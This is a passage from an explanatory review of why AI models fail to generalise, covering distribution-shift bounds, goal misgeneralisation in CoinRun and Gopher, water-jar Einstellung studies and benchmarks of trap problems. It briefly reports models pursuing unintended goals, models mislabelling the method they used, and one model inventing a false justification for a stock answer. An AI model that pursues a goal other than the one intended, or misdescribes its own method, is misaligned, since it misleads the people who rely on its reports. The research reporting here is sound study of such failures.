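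On the map of structures, the success rate at the first attempt fell from 18.8% inside the training region to 13.0% outside it. On the map of graph shapes, it was 13.1% in both regions. The models could produce unfamiliar curves with familiar kinds of formula, but they did worse when the formula needed an unfamiliar structure. Larger models did better in both regions, but the gap between familiar and unfamiliar structures grew. Some of this gap may exist because the programs outside the training region would be harder even for a model trained on them.

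A change in frequencies alone could lower the success rate more than leaving the support, which had lowered it by less than a third. Voigt and colleagues also drew three training sets from the whole collection, each with a different emphasis. The model whose training favoured variety in graph shapes solved 30.5% of new problems from its own mix and about 10% of those from the other two. The test sets may differ in difficulty, so a fairer comparison keeps the test the same. On a test varied in both structure and behaviour, this model solved 9.9%, about half the 19.3% solved by a model trained on that mix.

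So problems outside the support need not produce more errors than rare ones, but they are harder to fix because extra examples from the same source cannot correct the errors. Whether a problem lies outside the support may also matter less than how far it is from the training examples. When Voigt and colleagues tested models away from their main training mix, the programs the models solved were on average closer to a training example than those they failed. All of these models were small, with at most eight layers, and none wrote out intermediate steps. The experiment isolates the effect of the training distribution well, but the percentages are weak evidence about large reasoning models.

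### A bound on average error

Ben-David and colleagues asked how badly a model can do on new problems if it does well on familiar ones. They considered tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether an email is spam, and a model that moves from a source distribution $S$ to a target distribution $T$. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of rules the learner could acquire, and $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ the error rates of a rule $h$ on the two distributions. Leaving out a term for the uncertainty of finite samples, their result is

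$$\epsilon_T(h)\ \leq\ \epsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T)+\lambda.$$

The middle term, $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$, measures how much the two distributions differ with respect to the rules in $\mathcal H$. Any two rules disagree at some rate on $S$ and at some rate on $T$, and $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ is twice the largest gap between these rates over all pairs of rules. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest total error on $S$ and $T$ that any single rule in $\mathcal H$ achieves. It is large if no rule has low error on both, as when "9 + 5" means ordinary addition in one distribution and clock arithmetic in the other.

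The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$, the rule that achieves this lowest total. Write $\epsilon(h,h^*)$ for how often the two disagree. If $h$ is wrong on a target problem, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two rules disagree, so

$$\epsilon_T(h)\leq\epsilon_T(h^*)+\epsilon_T(h,h^*).$$

The rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on the target exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most half of $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$. On the source, the two rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so $\epsilon_S(h,h^*)\leq\epsilon_S(h)+\epsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

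The pupils who think that 0.25 is larger than 0.5 are an example. Suppose a learner must pick the larger of two decimals and can learn either the correct rule or the rule of comparing the digits as whole numbers. In each training pair, the two decimals have the same number of digits after the point, so both rules are always right. In the target pairs, one decimal has one digit and the other has two, and every digit is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 9. The whole-number rule always picks the longer decimal. It is wrong whenever the first digit of the longer decimal is smaller than the digit of the shorter one, which happens in 36 of 81 cases, or 4/9.

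Both rules have zero source error, and $\lambda$ is zero because the correct rule works everywhere. The rules never disagree on the source and disagree on 4/9 of the target, so half of $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ is 4/9. The bound is therefore 4/9 for each rule, which is exactly the error of the whole-number rule, while the correct rule makes no errors. Because the bound is the same for both rules, it can't be used to tell which one the learner has acquired.

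For a neural network, $\mathcal H$ is enormous. If it contains two rules that agree on every training problem and disagree on every new one, half of $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ equals 1. The bound then guarantees only that the error rate is at most 100%, which is true of any model. Researchers can estimate the divergence without knowing the answers to the problems, by training a classifier to tell source problems from target problems, but they need correct answers to target problems to estimate $\lambda$.

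An error rate averages over problems and counts every wrong answer alike, so even a tight bound on it would not show what the wrong answers are. For example, pupils with the three bugs that turn 63 − 29 into 46, 44 and 40 all go wrong on exactly the two-digit problems that need borrowing. Their error rates are equal on any mix of two-digit problems, although their answers differ.

### Changing problems under a fixed rule

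Theories that treat concept shift as a separate quantity usually measure it as the average of $|f_S(x)-f_T(x)|$ over the source or target distribution, where $f_S$ gives the right answers in the source and $f_T$ gives them in the target. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this measure breaks down when the two distributions have different supports. Only source problems determine $f_S$, so it can have any value on a target problem outside the source support. If the source is a worksheet with no borrowing problems, for instance, its answers do not determine whether $f_S$ gives 34 or 46 for 63 − 29. The measured shift could be zero or large, depending on which value is chosen.

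Chen and Xia's remedy is to compare different problems. They use optimal transport to pair problems in the target with nearby problems in the source at the lowest total distance, with a small extra term that makes the pairing unique. They define concept shift as the average difference between the answers of paired problems. Both problems in a pair have answers, so researchers can estimate the shift from data. In an enzyme-stability task, they trained a network on 60 enzyme families and estimated its error on 120 others. Their upper bound on the error was generally just above the measured error, and they traced the poor generalisation to large concept shifts between families.

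This definition works better for enzymes than for arithmetic. If 63 − 29 is paired with the training problem 63 − 23, the answers are 34 and 40. The pair therefore adds to the measured concept shift, even though both problems follow the same rule of subtraction. Chen and Xia's measure agrees with the older one only if the source and target problems have the same distribution.

Once we fix the notation, arithmetic has no concept shift in the ordinary sense. For every sum, $P(y\mid x)$ gives probability 1 to a single answer, in training and everywhere else, so an unfamiliar sum can only be a change in $P(x)$. But a model may respond to some cue in the problem and ignore the rest. Let $c$ be such a cue. How well it predicts the answer depends on the mix of problems:

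$$P(y\mid c)=\sum_x P(y\mid x)\,P(x\mid c).$$

The first factor in the sum never changes, but the second does, because a new mix of problems also changes the mix of problems that share a given cue. Covariate shift for the whole problem therefore produces concept shift for the cue.

In the decimals example, the cue is which string of digits makes the larger whole number. It picks the larger decimal in all training pairs and in 5/9 of the target pairs. On a worksheet made up only of pairs like 0.5 and 0.25, a model that relied on this cue would always choose the smaller decimal.

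Zhao describes the general case with a model that has two inputs. The first determines the right answer in every setting, while the second matches the answer with a probability that varies between settings. If the second input matches the answer 95% of the time in every training set but only 5% of the time in use, the accuracy of a learner that relies on it falls from 95% to 5%. Training sets with different match rates would reveal that the second input is unreliable, but adding more sets with the same rate would not.

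### Wrong goals and lost abilities

A model can also fail a task while remaining highly skilled. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple video game, CoinRun, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). An agent (a system that chooses actions) starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still skilfully reached the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

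Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its abilities but pursues a different goal from the one it was trained for. An agent that dies or gets stuck shows a capability failure instead. During training, moving right and collecting the coin earned the same reward, so the rewards favoured neither goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels added the unfamiliar situation to the training distribution and greatly reduced the problem.

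The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply moving right. To test this, the researchers made the wall passable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Yet the critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward and guides learning, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The critic had therefore learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses the agent's actions.

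Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as occurring when the reward is low and the agent's path is more probable under a mixture of goal-seeking policies than under a mixture of policies without goals. They calculated this in a small maze, where the probability of being goal-seeking was 0.9999 for an agent that went to the place where the goal used to be and 0.07 for one that got stuck. But the calculation requires a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each, and it soon becomes too large to carry out in complex settings.

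In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define goal misgeneralization in a way that applies beyond reinforcement learning. It occurs when a model is capable of the intended task in the new setting but its behaviour fits some other goal. They count a model as capable if a little tuning or a better prompt would quickly get it to do the task, and they call this definition provisional. They do not require the model to represent a goal internally.

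In one of their examples, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked dialogues about evaluating expressions such as $j+o-6$. Each expression had two unknowns, and the model asked the user for their values before answering. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and, on being told 6, answered 8. Shah and colleagues describe the unintended goal as asking at least one question before answering. The dialogue is equally consistent with the model having learned a procedure whose first step is to ask for a value, and following that step even though no value was missing.

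The pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger raises the same difficulty. We would normally say that this pupil has the right goal and a faulty method. On Shah and colleagues' definition, the pupil's work also perfectly fits the goal of finding the difference between the digits in each column. If a short lesson would teach the pupil to borrow, the case arguably counts as goal misgeneralisation. For a person, other evidence can help us choose between the two descriptions, such as the pupil's disappointment at a low mark. A network that maps questions to answers may show no behaviour that separates them, and Langosco and colleagues say that the distinction is difficult to draw in supervised learning, where a model trains on examples with correct answers.

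The two failures can also share a cause. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concerns agents that propose their own targets and then assess them. Judging whether a target is within reach takes skill, so an agent that judges better will choose fewer bad targets and fail less often at the ones it chooses. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) traces goal misgeneralisation to training environments that are ambiguous between two goals. This ambiguity has the same form as the one between two rules for subtraction.

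The distinction still matters where a system acts on the world. Shah and colleagues tested an existing agent that had learned in training to follow an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong route, the agent followed it and kept collecting penalties, whereas an agent that did nothing would have scored about zero. In arithmetic and puzzles, where the question sets the goal, asking what went wrong in the procedure is more useful.

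### Two published taxonomies

Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 449 papers, with 619 experiments, on how language-processing models generalise. Their GenBench taxonomy, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, classifies each experiment by its motivation, the type of generalisation, the type and source of the data shift, and the stage at which the shift occurs, such as between pre-training and testing. The types of generalisation include using known parts in new combinations and moving to new tasks, languages or subject areas.

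The taxonomy classifies tests, so it would describe two experiments identically even if one model failed an addition test by misaligning the numbers and the other failed it by losing a carry. Failing a long calculation doesn't prove that a model never learned the intended task, since someone who has learned addition properly will still make slips in a sum with fifty columns. Hupkes and colleagues also note that some researchers treat any failure to generalise as such proof.

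*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) classifies failures by the kind of reasoning involved, from social judgement to formal logic and physical tasks, and by the nature of the failure. Fundamental failures come from a model's architecture or training and affect many tasks. They include errors in counting, basic arithmetic and combining known facts. Application-specific limitations affect a particular field, and robustness issues appear when small changes to a question alter the model's answer.

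These categories overlap. Song and colleagues describe cognitive biases, for instance, as fundamental failures that show up as robustness issues. A failure can also count as fundamental when it is intrinsic to only one kind of model. Their examples include the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". Researchers found it in GPT models, which predict text from left to right, but not in BERT, which uses the words on both sides. Placing a failure in this category requires knowing its cause, which is usually what an investigator is trying to find. Their description of compositional failures is more practical because an experimenter can check directly whether a model succeeds at each component but fails to integrate them.

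### Where the failure enters

A learner can get a problem wrong by choosing the wrong procedure, using a faulty version of the right one, making a mistake while carrying it out, or joining several steps together incorrectly. The table shows how each of these could lead someone to answer 63 − 29 with 46.

| Where the failure enters | How it produces 46 | A test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The learner can borrow but uses the method for problems without borrowing | Tell the learner to borrow, and see whether the answers become correct |
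| Content of the rule | The learner's only rule is to take the smaller digit from the larger | Check whether that rule predicts every digit on a new set of problems, even after an instruction to borrow |
| Execution | The learner knows the method but reads the 3 and the 9 in the wrong order this once | Set similar problems and see whether the error disappears or changes |
| Combination | The learner can turn 63 into five tens and thirteen units, and can work out 13 − 9 and 5 − 2, but leaves out the borrowing in the full problem | Set each step separately, then together |

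Errors of selection and errors of content are the hardest to separate. The smaller-from-larger rule works on problems without borrowing, so using it on 63 − 29 also means applying a method where its conditions fail. The error is one of selection if the learner has a correct procedure available but does not use it, and one of content if the learner has no correct procedure.

The tests can mislead too. An instruction to borrow may teach a missing step instead of prompting the learner to use a known one, so it should name the method without explaining it. Repeating the same question is a poor test of a language model, because software that always picks the most probable token will repeat even an accidental error. New problems of the same form avoid this. It also makes sense to test for execution errors first. If 46 was a slip, the next answer will probably be right whatever the experimenter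 does, and a hint given in between would seem to have fixed a selection error when there was none.

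## A familiar method used where its conditions no longer hold

In a selection error, the learner has a suitable method but uses one whose conditions the problem does not meet. The classic experiment on such errors in people uses jars of water.

### Luchins's water jars

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments with thousands of people of all ages. In each problem, participants had to measure out a certain amount of water using three unmarked jars of known sizes, A, B and C. In an example from Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it into A once and into C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100.

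*On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) describes an experiment in which people used jars of sizes A, B and C to measure out a target amount. They first solved six practice problems that all needed the same long method, B − A − 2C. The next two problems also had a short solution. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, for example, the long method gives 49 − 23 − 6 = 20, but so does 23 − 3. The long method failed on the next problem, which had jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25. It gives 76 − 28 − 6 = 42, and only A − C gives 25. The last two problems again had both long and short solutions.

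The formulas B − A − 2C and A − C agree exactly when B = 2A + C. This holds for jars of 23, 49 and 3, because 2 × 23 + 3 = 49, but not for jars of 28, 76 and 3. Both problems have three jars and a target, with the largest jar in the middle, so they look alike to anyone who does not do the arithmetic.

In one group of college freshmen, 77% of the solutions to the first two test problems used the long method, and these were still correct. Shulman pointed out that a practised person can apply the long method in seconds and might need more time to find the short one. Missing the answer when the long method does not work is a more serious failure. Luchins timed people on a problem of this kind.

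In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) randomly assigned 81 students to receive between 0 and 40 practice problems. They then gave all the students the same kinds of test and counted the failures.

| Practice problems | Used the short method on both of the first two test problems | Solved the problem that only the short method solves |
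|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

One practice problem was enough to make most students prefer the long method, but many failures appeared only after 20 or more practice problems. Crooks and McNeil concluded that Luchins was wrong to say that practice beyond the first problem made no difference. The groups were small, and the percentages imply that the last one had 14 students, six of whom solved the problem. Tiredness is unlikely to be the main cause of the failures, since 79 of the 81 students had just solved both of the preceding problems. Some of those who failed may have seen that the long method gave 42 instead of 25 but found no other method.

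The habit is hard to break. Shulman reports that Luchins and a colleague later gave people real jars and water, but this did little to weaken the habit. Luchins also found that people kept to the long method more when they had to hurry.

### How a problem calls up a method

A solver can choose a method by checking that its conditions hold or by noticing features of the problem that usually go with it. Checking is more reliable but takes extra work, and on familiar problems it never changes the answer. All of Luchins's practice problems met the conditions of the long method, so people who stopped checking did just as well on them.

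Language models may acquire the same habit in training. Most textbook exercises can be solved with the method taught in the chapter, so a model can get them right without checking whether the method's conditions hold. If a later problem shares most of its wording with those exercises, the model is likely to begin their usual solution, and writing the opening makes the next step more likely too. A changed condition may take up only a few words, and it affects the answer only if the model has learned to use those words.

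This account fits how language models produce text, but the experiments below examine answers and written working, not calculations inside the network. They can show that a model used the wrong method, and sometimes that it had the information it needed, but not what triggered the method.

### Traps built from textbook problems

The most careful test of selection errors in recent models comes from atmospheric science. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced AtmosCoder-Bench, a set of 436 problems from 13 textbooks. A model answers each problem by writing a short program, which the researchers run, so a slip in the model's own arithmetic cannot make a sound method give a wrong answer. An answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference value.

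They then built 67 traps, each by changing one detail of a different problem in the set so that the standard method for the original problem gives a wrong answer. Before testing any model on a trap, they wrote a program that applies the standard method anyway and stored its results. If a model returns all of those values to within 2%, it very probably used the standard method. The stored wrong answers differ from the right ones by at least 13%, and typically by 65%.

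Ran and colleagues ran nine configurations three times each, where a configuration is a model with extended reasoning switched on or off. Their main measure leaves out traps whose original problem the model could not solve in the first place:

$$\text{trap gap}=\frac{\text{traps failed, among those whose original the model solved}}{\text{all traps whose original the model solved}}.$$

| Model | Extended reasoning | Original problems solved | Traps solved | Trap gap |
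|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | on | 98.0% | 96.0% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | on | 97.0% | 96.5% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | on | 90.5% | 87.1% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | off | 90.5% | 88.6% | 7% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | on | 88.1% | 82.1% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | off | 81.6% | 72.6% | 21% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | off | 83.1% | 73.1% | 21% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | on | 85.1% | 64.7% | 29% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | off | 66.7% | 57.2% | 36% |

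The gap falls from 36% for the weakest configuration to 3% for the strongest two. Extended reasoning narrowed the gap for all four models tested with and without it, but did not close it for any.

Both ends of this range are inexact measures of selection errors. GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the 67 traps, and Ran and colleagues kept a trap only if a leading model could solve it with careful reasoning. Both steps favour the strongest models, so they treat the 3% as a lower bound. At the other end, the gap includes every failure, whatever its cause. A model that solves a problem only some of the time may succeed on the original and fail on the trap by chance, and this must account for part of the 36%.

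In the hardest traps, the problem falls outside the range where an approximation is accurate. The configurations solved 42% of these, compared with 63% of traps that depend on a geometric detail and between 78% and 87% of the other four kinds, such as a reversed direction or the wrong kind of average. These rates include models that could not solve the original problem, so some of the difference may arise because the original problems were harder.

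In the clearest case, two balls 4 cm across lie on a frictionless surface at 43° north, with their centres 8 cm apart. Someone pushes them straight at each other at equal speed. Because the Earth rotates, each ball veers slightly to its right, and the question is how fast they must go to just miss each other.

Let $S$ be the distance between the centres, $d$ the diameter, $v$ the speed and $f$ the strength of the sideways effect, about $10^{-4}$ per second at this latitude. The standard method assumes that the balls meet halfway. Each takes a time $S/2v$ to get there and drifts sideways by $\tfrac12 fv(S/2v)^2=fS^2/8v$. They drift in opposite directions, so the gap between their centres is twice that, and setting it equal to $d$ gives

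$$v=\frac{fS^2}{4d}.$$

But these balls are so large that they would touch when their centres were still 4 cm apart, well before the halfway point. An exact solution follows one ball as seen from the other. Its path is a circle of radius $R=2v/f$, and its closest approach is $\sqrt{S^2+R^2}-R$. Setting this equal to $d$ gives

$$v=\frac{f(S^2-d^2)}{4d}.$$

The standard answer is too high by a fraction $d^2/(S^2-d^2)$. This error is one third here but only 0.01% for balls a hundred diameters apart, so the approximation is very accurate when the balls are small and far apart.

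Only five of the 27 runs solved this trap problem. Eighteen runs, from seven of the nine configurations, returned the wrong value the researchers had predicted. These configurations could solve the original problem, and their written working assumed that the centres reach the midpoint. Independent slips are very unlikely to produce the same wrong number 18 times.

Other traps show that a model can note a condition without acting on it. One involves winds at 80° north, where the formulas for a flat surface leave out large terms. DeepSeek-V4-flash, with reasoning on, copied the latitude and the Earth's radius into its program, marked them "not needed" and used the flat formulas. Twelve of the 27 runs returned all three predicted wrong values. Another trap gives the average heat flow through a layer of air, but the standard formula needs the flow at the ground, which is twice as large here.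 GPT-5.5 correctly labelled the number as an average in a comment, then put it into the formula unchanged.

A model can name the method it was told to use and still apply a different one. An ordinary benchmark problem about the smell from a factory chimney specifies Turner's coefficients. Ran and colleagues found 23 responses that used Briggs's coefficients instead, and 21 of these labelled them as Turner's. The researchers exclude this problem from their statistics because published formulas for Turner's charts differ. The mislabelling is still informative, because anyone who read only the model's description of its method would think it had followed the instruction.

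### When only the numbers or the wording change

Ran and colleagues also altered the ordinary problems in ways that left the standard method valid. They made 1,730 versions with new numbers and 2,180 with new wording, and tested 16 configurations on them, including the nine tested on the traps. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found that no configuration's accuracy differed significantly between the original and altered problems, although the test could have missed a difference of about two percentage points.

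Many researchers change the numbers in a problem to find out whether a model has memorised the answer. This does not test whether the model checks that the conditions for its method hold. A model that chooses a method by surface features will pass, because those features still lead it to the right method.

Older models could fail even when only the numbers changed. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) gave models a simple problem in which Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and asked how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They wrote four versions with different small numbers and ran each at least 30 times per model and prompt.

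GPT-4 averaged 48%, but it was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%, and their scores also varied widely between versions. Most of the other models averaged below 40%. The variation remained when the prompt asked the model to think carefully.

To find out whether the models had trouble with the numbers or with family relations, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the opening sentence and changed the question. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original, M + 1. The models did well on all three, and the large swings mostly disappeared. They could therefore add one to M and count Alice as a girl, but they did not reliably do so when the original question required it.

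Reasoning models did better, but many were still unreliable. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% on six versions of a similar problem about friends, although it scored 97% on MATH-500, a set of much harder mathematics problems. A smaller model trained on worked solutions from the DeepSeek-R1 family scored 94% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends problem. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on this problem and two harder ones, and their scores varied little.

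The two sets of results are compatible. The models Nezhurina and colleagues tested date from mid-2025 or before, and most of those Ran and colleagues tested are newer. Ran and colleagues also averaged over hundreds of problems, where a gain on one can cancel a loss on another, while Nezhurina and colleagues ran each version of a single problem many times. The newer models may therefore still have swings on individual problems that the average does not show.

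### A solution already in the prompt

Luchins's participants formed their habit during the experiment. A model's weights do not change during a conversation, but earlier text in the conversation can have a similar effect. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put a solution in the prompt, either as the user's suggestion or as an answer the model had supposedly given before. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro with limited extended reasoning, and seven small open models.

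The experiment closest to the water jars used correct solutions. Nam and colleagues wrote an unusual but valid program for each of five programming problems. One problem asks whether a short string of the letters a, b and c can be put in order with at most one swap. Their program lists the answer for every possible string. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had its own method, which counts the letters that are out of place, but it copied the list exactly after seeing it. The list works for three letters but would be useless for a longer string.

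They then counted the different programs in 50 attempts. On the first three problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 13, 3 and 27 different programs without an example. After five earlier turns that contained the example, it wrote the same program all 50 times for each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less affected, writing 50 different programs per problem when the user suggested the solution and between 38 and 45 after five turns. Programs that differ by a single character count as different, so these numbers overstate how many methods the models tried.

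On 43 geometry problems, the three large models' accuracy fell by an average of 39% when the user suggested a wrong answer and 37% when the wrong answer appeared as the model's own. In programming, it fell by 45% and 36%, respectively. Each model's programming set contained 50 problems it had failed on its first try, so the programming figures do not apply to problems it finds easy.

Much of this effect is probably not a selection error. A model that repeats a wrong number from the prompt may be deferring to the user or keeping its answers consistent, without having chosen any method. The results from the seven small models make this plausible. Nam and colleagues gave these models four-option multiple-choice questions and picked the planted wrong answer at random, so a model that answered wrongly would choose it a third of the time by chance. After ten repetitions, the planted answer made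 up between 75% and 99% of the models' wrong answers. The correct but unusual programs are better evidence that an example can determine which method a model uses.

A more direct imitation of Luchins's design found little effect. In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) gave three models sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, in which the 7s cancel, and sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, in which nothing cancels. Practice on one kind before the other lowered accuracy in only one of 12 comparisons, and by a single problem. But each comparison used six problems, too few to detect anything but a large effect. The long method of adding everything up also works on both kinds, so practising it could never produce a wrong answer like 42 in the water jars.

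### Familiar puzzles with a changed condition

Famous puzzles are a natural place to look for selection errors, because their standard solutions will have appeared many times in a model's training data. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) had already connected Luchins's work with language models, using a British quiz show's word puzzles, which contain deliberate false leads. GPT-4 did much worse on them than expert players did.

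For *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues wrote 149 altered versions of 25 well-known puzzles, each version with a different answer from the original. The leading models were almost perfect on the originals. Among the models they label "thinking", o3 solved 60% of the altered versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58% and Claude Sonnet 4 54%. In the other group, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 48%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-4o 30%. Five small open models solved between 22% and 50%.

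The two groups contain different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 25 of the altered puzzles that the newer Claude Sonnet 4 failed. AtmosCoder-Bench isolates the effect of reasoning better because it tests the same model with reasoning on and off.

One of the puzzles puts three ants at the corners of a triangle. In the usual version, each ant picks a direction at random, and they avoid a collision only if all three go the same way round. That happens in two of eight cases, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never collide. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4 for this version.

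### Typing errors, ambiguity and memory

A model may give the familiar answer to an altered puzzle because it treats the change as a typo, as a person reasonably might, and answers the question the user seems to have intended. One of the three models in the ants example wrote that it was interpreting the odd phrase as "randomly pick a direction", then solved that problem correctly. This is hard to call a selection error, because the method suits the problem as the model interpreted it. The other two models gave the same answer without comment, so we cannot tell whether they detected the change.

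Another puzzle fits this explanation less well. In the original, a condemned man should choose the room of lions that have not eaten for three years, because they must be dead. The altered version changes "years" to "days". One model repeated "3 days" in its answer and gave as its reason that the lions would be dead or extremely weak, although lions often go that long between meals. If the model had treated "days" as a mistake for "years", it would not have needed a false claim about three days to support the stock answer.

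If models failed mainly because they took the alterations for mistakes and corrected them, telling them to take the wording literally should remove most of the errors. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried a prompt that told the five small models to read the problem twice, not to use memorised solutions and not to assume a standard interpretation. Accuracy rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points, and the best model still failed 44% of the altered puzzles. This is only moderate evidence against the explanation, because small models may not follow such instructions well.

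The traps in AtmosCoder-Bench are stronger evidence against the typing-error explanation, because most of them do not look like mistakes. A latitude of 80° is as natural in an exercise as 40°. The heat-flow trap includes a clause about how the flow changes with height, which nobody would type by accident. GPT-5.5 had also recorded in its program that the number was an average. So the typing-error explanation probably accounts for some failures on altered puzzles but few on the traps.

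Ambiguity is also a bigger problem for the puzzles. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting "a single fur wet". The official answer is that the dog is bald. The usual answer, that the river is frozen, does not fit a hot day, but a reader could rule it out and still not think of a bald dog. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote 43 of the more open puzzles to narrow the possible answers, and the dog puzzle became a choice between a frozen river and a bald dog. Some answers marked wrong on the open versions may therefore have been reasonable, since the marking scheme accepts only one answer.

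To avoid ambiguous traps, Ran and colleagues required each one to have exactly one defensible answer and checked them all by hand. The two strongest configurations solved about 96% of the traps, which would be very unlikely if many were ambiguous. The problem about Alice assumes that all the children have the same parents, but that assumption cannot explain why a model gets the problem right with some numbers and wrong with others.

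The last rival explanation is that the model has memorised the original problem's answer and is not using any method. This is possible for the ants, where 3/4 is the well-known answer, but not for the two balls. The predicted wrong speed for the balls comes from putting the new sizes and distances into the standard formula, so a model could not have copied it from a textbook solution with other numbers. Ran and colleagues also checked whether wrong answers to the ordinary problems with new numbers repeated the original answers. They found signs of memorised answers for only 12 of the 346 problems that had such versions.

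A model can also memorise how to solve one form of a problem without learning when the solution applies. Nezhurina and colleagues published the problem about Alice in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out the next month and solved nearly every version, even when Bob replaced Alice. It did far worse on a new version that mentioned both Alice and Bob. The researchers suspect that the published problem had entered the model's training data, although a month leaves little time for that.

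They tested the idea by training another model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the problem. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to almost perfect on most versions of the original problem, and it also did well when Bob replaced Alice. It still did badly on the version with both children. This shows that training on one form of a problem can produce the same pattern seen in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it does not prove that Claude had seen the problem. Llama had learned a procedure from the examples that worked for any small numbers of brothers and sisters, but not when the same family was described slightly differently.

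## A narrow rule learned in place of the general one

Sometimes a model has no suitable method to select because it learned a narrower rule than its developers wanted. Many rules fit any finite set of examples, so the rule a model learns depends on which of them training favours.

### Shorter rules that fit the data

To define a shortcut formally, Yang and colleagues give each rule a length, the number of bits it takes to describe the rule in a fixed language. Few rules can be short, because at most $2^k$ of them have length $k$ or less. Write $|r|$ for the length of a rule $r$. If $r$ agrees with the correct rule $f$ on the training set $X$, it is a shortcut when

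$$|r|<|f|.$$

A learner that always picks the shortest rule consistent with its examples will never pick $f$ if a shortcut exists.

Their simplest example is a task about strings of 0s and 1s. The correct rule accepts strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, such as 01, 0011 or 000111. Suppose the training set is all 30 strings of one to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify, so a rule that accepts only those two strings makes no mistakes in training. Listing two strings can take fewer bits than describing how to count and compare, and in that case the learner keeps the list and rejects 000111.

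Training on longer strings would eventually make the general rule shorter than the list. For strings of up to 20 digits, the list needs ten entries totaling 110 digits, while the counting procedure stays the same length. The list becomes the longer of the two sooner if the language the rules are written in has a simple instruction for counting, so whether a rule is a shortcut depends partly on that language.

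Neural networks have a similar preference, known as simplicity bias. According to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), networks lean towards simple functions even before training. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a trade-off between the length of a rule and its mistakes. For $N$ training examples, the learner picks the rule with the lowest

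$$\text{cost}(r)=|r|+N\,d(r),$$

where $d(r)$ is the average number of extra bits per example needed to make up for the rule's poor predictions. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits and costs 0.1 extra bits per example, while the general rule takes 1,100 bits and costs nothing extra. The shortcut is cheaper up to 10,000 examples, and the general rule is cheaper after that. But if the shortcut makes no mistakes in training, $d(r)$ is zero for both rules and the shortcut stays cheaper however large $N$ becomes.

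Marty and colleagues tested this with networks that classified images of handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The colour of the digit often matched the answer. With little data the networks relied on colour, and with more data they switched to the digit's shape. In another version, a pattern of pixels at the edge of the image predicted the answer even better than the shape did, but only for a network that had memorised many such patterns. More data was harmful here because the networks switched from the shape to the patterns, which would be useless on images from elsewhere.

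The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This close match is less surprising given that Marty and colleagues estimated a rule's length from how quickly a network learned that rule alone, so their "simple" rules were the ones networks learn quickly. Still, they used these separate measurements to correctly predict what networks would do when several rules were available.

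### A carry rule that checks two columns

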